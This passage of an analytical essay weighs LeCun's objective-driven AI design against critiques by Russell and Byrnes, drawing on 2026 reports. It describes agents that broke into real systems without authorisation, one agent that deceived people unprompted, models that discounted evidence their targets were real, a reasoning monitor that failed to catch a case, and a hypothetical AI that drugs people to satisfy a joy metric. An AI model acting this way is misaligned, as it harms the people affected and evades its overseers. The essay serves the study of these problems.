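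These findings favour LeCun on the question of drives. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything or escape oversight. One model tried to abandon its task before it attacked anyone, and another stopped when it realised its target was real, though reruns suggest this was partly luck. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reached a similar judgment about the incidents known by July, including one at OpenAI.

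They count against LeCun's conclusion that machines without such drives won't behave this way. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an account that would help with the task. This is a convergent subgoal on a small scale, but it is only modest evidence for Russell's full argument, because nobody tried to switch the models off during a run and their assigned task was already to break into a computer. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

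The finding about concealment applies only to those four cases. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a separate set of tests in July, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent used deception without being told to, and the institute concluded that this had emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. Mythos 5 made 43 runs, including nine of those ten, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October, AISI (2026) published an inquiry into how alignment failures had contributed to the unauthorised actions. The case supports Russell more strongly than Anthropic's four do, because deceiving people could serve many different goals.

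Results from newer models give some support to LeCun's belief that harmful behavior in AI systems can be corrected. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic tentatively attributes the drop to changes in training. However, the later models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

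Anthropic also tested something close to LeCun's specialised defender by checking whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. The cyberattack filters in one of its public models would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

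## How an AI's objective could be designed

Three months after the NYU conference, LeCun proposed a way to design an AI's objective. He presented it in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California, and his slides, *A Path to AI*, contain the fullest early version. It is unclear whether he had discussed it at NYU, but he had already described most of the other parts of the system in public. insideBIGDATA's *Field Report* (2016), published five days after the NYU talk, covers another talk, in which he described intelligence as a combination of perception, a predictive model, memory, and reasoning and planning, but did not include an objective.

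In the 2017 design, perception first estimates the state of the world. A part called the actor then proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the outcome, and a critic estimates the cost of that outcome. The system repeats this for other sequences and acts on the one with the lowest predicted cost. LeCun credited much of this to earlier work. He cited Dyna, a 1991 design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and traced the mathematics of improving a simulated plan to control theorists of the late 1950s.

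The cost has two parts. One is a hardwired safeguard, which LeCun called "the instinct". The other is trainable and estimates what human trainers value. If *s* is a predicted state of the world, then

cost(*s*) = *H*(*s*) + *L*(*s*),

where *H* is the hardwired cost and *L* the learned one. A plan that leads through the states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ has the total cost

cost(*s*₁) + cost(*s*₂) + … + cost(*s*ₙ),

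and the system carries out the plan with the lowest total. (The slides show the two parts side by side without a formula. Adding them is the simplest way to combine them.)

LeCun found it reassuring that the AI systems of 2019 almost never used their objectives once trained, but the machine he proposed uses its objective whenever it acts, searching for the plan that scores best. Designers can read and change a hardwired term in that objective, whereas a trained network's aims are hard to find among its parameters. But such a machine is also exactly the kind of optimiser Russell had in mind with his coffee robot.

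### Learning what people value

Designers can hardwire only what they think of and know how to write down. LeCun wanted the trainable part to supply the rest through inverse reinforcement learning. The machine watches someone behave and works out which objective would explain that behavior, instead of receiving a reward from its designers. If a trainer keeps choosing action *a* when action *b* is available, the machine infers that *L*(*a*) is lower than *L*(*b*).

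Russell had formulated this problem in 1998, and LeCun wrote on his slide that he was agreeing with him "for once". By 2016, however, Russell and his colleagues were working on a version in which the machine remains uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. LeCun's slides don't include this uncertainty, and the agent they describe minimises whatever cost it has learned.

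It would be useful for a robot to doubt its conclusions about what its trainer wants, because behaviour rarely has only one explanation. Suppose the trainer always carries a hot kettle around a rug. She may want to keep the rug clean, or she may be worried about a child who usually plays there. Both explanations fit everything the robot has seen, but if the child plays beside the rug one day, the right route depends on which explanation is true.

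LeCun proposed an adversarial form of the method, related to the one he hoped would fix blurry video predictions. The trainable objective learns to tell the trainers' actions from the agent's and gives the trainers' actions a lower cost. The agent then changes its behaviour to lower its own cost. Suppose trainers hand over a knife handle-first and the agent hands it over blade-first. The objective learns to assign a higher cost to blade-first, so the agent turns the knife around. Training then moves on to another difference, such as speed, and continues until the agent's actions are hard to tell from the trainers'.

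With this method, nobody has to write a rule about knives. But the objective is learned only from situations that come up in training, and a planner with a good world model will consider many others.

### How a planner finds the errors

Suppose a hospital asks such a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system considers three plans. Plan A adds evening clinics, plan B sends some patients to another hospital, and plan C quietly drops the patients least likely to complain. The hardwired safeguards forbid wrong drugs and excessive doses, so they add no penalty to any of the three plans.

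| Plan | True cost to people | Learned cost | Hardwired cost | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The system picks C, the worst plan, because its learned cost for C is too low, even though its learned costs for A and B are exactly right. Overestimating a plan's cost does much less damage. If the system had instead overrated the cost of A at 5 and judged the others correctly, it would have picked B, which is only slightly worse than A.

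The danger also grows with the number of plans the system considers. If one plan in a thousand is harmful but looks cheap, and the errors are independent, a search through 5,000 plans will include at least one such plan with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

LeCun used the same arithmetic against language models, with tokens in place of plans. It has the same weakness here, because it assumes that errors are independent, and real errors are not. Designers could also restrict the search to plans close to what the trainers did, but that would rule out many of the new solutions that make planning worthwhile.

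LeCun answers, as in the 2019 debate, that designers can add terms to the objective as problems appear. In the hospital example, a term that adds 10 for dropping patients would raise the total for C to 11, so the system would pick A.

That works if someone notices the harm and can still undo it. The next search might turn up plan D, which keeps every patient on the list but offers some of them appointments they can't attend. If D has a true cost of 9 and a learned cost of 1.5, the system will prefer D to A. Designers can forbid D too, but a list of prohibitions is enough only if the harmful plans are few or share something a designer can specify. LeCun could reply that corrections should also go into the trainable part, so that the system learns from C why D is wrong. This is a better answer than a longer list, but it relies on the system generalising as people would, which it failed to do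 with C.

### The 2022 version and Byrnes's criticism

LeCun developed the design further in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which calls the hardwired objective the intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost is a single number that measures the agent's discomfort. LeCun suggested that it might reflect pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure at being around people or being praised by them, and displeasure when they are in pain. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI good motives, collected the paper's passages on this objective in Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

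This list is surprising because in 2015 LeCun had seen no reason to give machines curiosity or an instinct for self-preservation. By 2022 he had practical reasons. Curiosity gives the world model a wider range of experience to learn from, and a robot that registers overheating or a low battery is less likely to break down. Still, he was now proposing to build in some of the drives whose absence had been his reason not to worry about AI.

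The trainable part had also changed. In 2017 it learned what human trainers value, but in the passages Byrnes quotes and discusses, it predicts future intrinsic cost. Concern for people therefore has to come mainly from the hardwired drives, which designers have to get right.

LeCun wanted to lock the intrinsic cost against both learning and outside modification, to stop the agent drifting into bad behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with his 2019 answer, because designers can't add a term to the hardwired part when the machine misbehaves if nobody can modify it. They could put new terms elsewhere or replace the machine with a corrected version, but the lock described in the paper would preserve any mistakes in the intrinsic cost along with its safeguards.

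The first of Byrnes's two main criticisms is that several of the proposed drives would lead to instrumental convergence. An AI that dislikes a low battery and realises that people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Designers could leave such drives out, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for the AI to work. He adds that useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell, raise the same problem.

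Byrnes's second criticism is that nobody knows how to write the drives meant to make an AI kind. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people label video frames according to whether the humans in view are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network on those labels, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they are delirious and thank it. The network might well give this scene very high scores for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain.

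That is a more dramatic version of plan C. The frozen network must evaluate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the trainable critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the AI has tried. In both cases, the AI's search for low costs leads it towards errors that make costs look too low.

LeCun could fairly object that he never proposed this particular network, and Byrnes admits that he may have misread him. But any hardwired measure of human joy has to be computed from cameras, microphones or other sensors, and a capable planner might satisfy that measure without making people happy. Byrnes's prediction that the resulting AI would probably try to escape human control is less convincing, because it depends on details nobody has specified. He accepts that an AI could in principle have drives toward kindness, since most human brains have them.

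LeCun does not seem to have answered Byrnes directly. They differ mainly over priorities. Byrnes compares the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that leaves the problem of its attitude to humans for later. He thinks researchers should halt the rest of the programme until they have solved that problem. LeCun expects to solve it while building the machine, as engineers do with other machines.

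### From the instinct to guardrails

LeCun now calls the approach objective-driven AI. In his Harvard slides of March 2024, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated this while still at Meta, in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. Fine-tuning is extra training that makes a finished model less likely to give unwanted answers, whereas LeCun wants a system that checks each plan before acting on it. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at MIT he presented his ideas on safety as an answer to how to solve the alignment problem.

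LeCun has pursued the idea commercially at AMI Labs since leaving Meta in late 2025. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* lists "controllable and safe" as one of four aims for its systems. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs Real World Real Intelligence*, its agents will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

Taken literally, "subject to" describes a limit rather than a penalty:

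minimise the cost of the task, provided that *G*(*s*) ≤ 0 in every predicted state *s*,

where *G* is positive whenever a state is unsafe. A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty, but nothing can outweigh a limit. If the hospital's designers made dropping patients a violation, the system would reject plan C however attractive it looked. But if no guardrail covered plan C, the system would still choose it.

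A guardrail also depends on the world model, because the system can rule out only the harms it predicts. LeCun's planner would improve on agents that act without predicting the consequences, provided its predictions were good. But if the world model failed to predict that a robot arm would hit someone behind a pallet, a rule against hitting people would not stop the arm.

AMI Labs has chosen some markets where this approach has a good chance of working. In industrial process control, which it lists first, many of the dangers involve physical quantities that sensors already measure, such as pressure and temperature. The company also lists healthcare and wearable devices, where harms can include deceiving a customer or making a patient dependent, and it is much harder to write *G* for these.

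No one seems to have published a test of these guardrails against a planner strong enough to find gaps in them. Researchers could test them by giving the system tasks in which the plan that best meets its objective does some harm that no guardrail covers, and counting how often the system chooses that plan. Without such evidence, "safe by design" describes LeCun's goal for the system rather than a demonstrated property.

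LeCun has become more open about the difficulty, but no more worried. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that objective-driven systems should be able to check safety constraints before they act. He conceded that this was not simple to achieve but insisted that it was an engineering problem, according to JRJ's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). JRJ also reports him as saying that users can get around language models' safety limits with carefully written prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a model completely. 박 quotes him more optimistically from the same event, saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He presumably meant that fine-tuning helps but doesn't guarantee safe answers.

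LeCun applies the same engineering view to the year's incidents with AI agents, which include a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he calls them "totally preventable" and blames badly built sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep agents away from real systems. He says, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He means this as reassurance, but Russell's warning was about machines that do exactly what their objective asks. His description is also too generous to the agents in the incidents Anthropic studied, which discounted evidence that their targets were real. Better sandboxes would have prevented those break-ins but would not have corrected the agents' behaviour.

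### Whether developers can rely on their safeguards

Today's developers mostly rely on the methods LeCun wants to replace. They train a language model to behave well, then add filters and monitors in case it doesn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this is enough for now. The company considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

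METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

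Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. Because of the veto, their criticisms are stronger evidence than their agreement.

The review supports LeCun's complaint that fine-tuning cannot guarantee safety, but it provides no evidence that his own design would do better. Its reassurance, like that in his NYU remarks, depends on machines not yet being capable enough to pose a serious threat. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and developers would then have to depend on safeguards that METR did not find convincing.

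Ordinary mistakes can also defeat a safeguard. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of automatic filter, that bears on the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The filter guards against misuse by people, not a model's own aims, and LeCun would no doubt call the lapse preventable. But his guardrails would need the same upkeep, and a machine that plans around whatever they leave open would have a long time to exploit such a gap.
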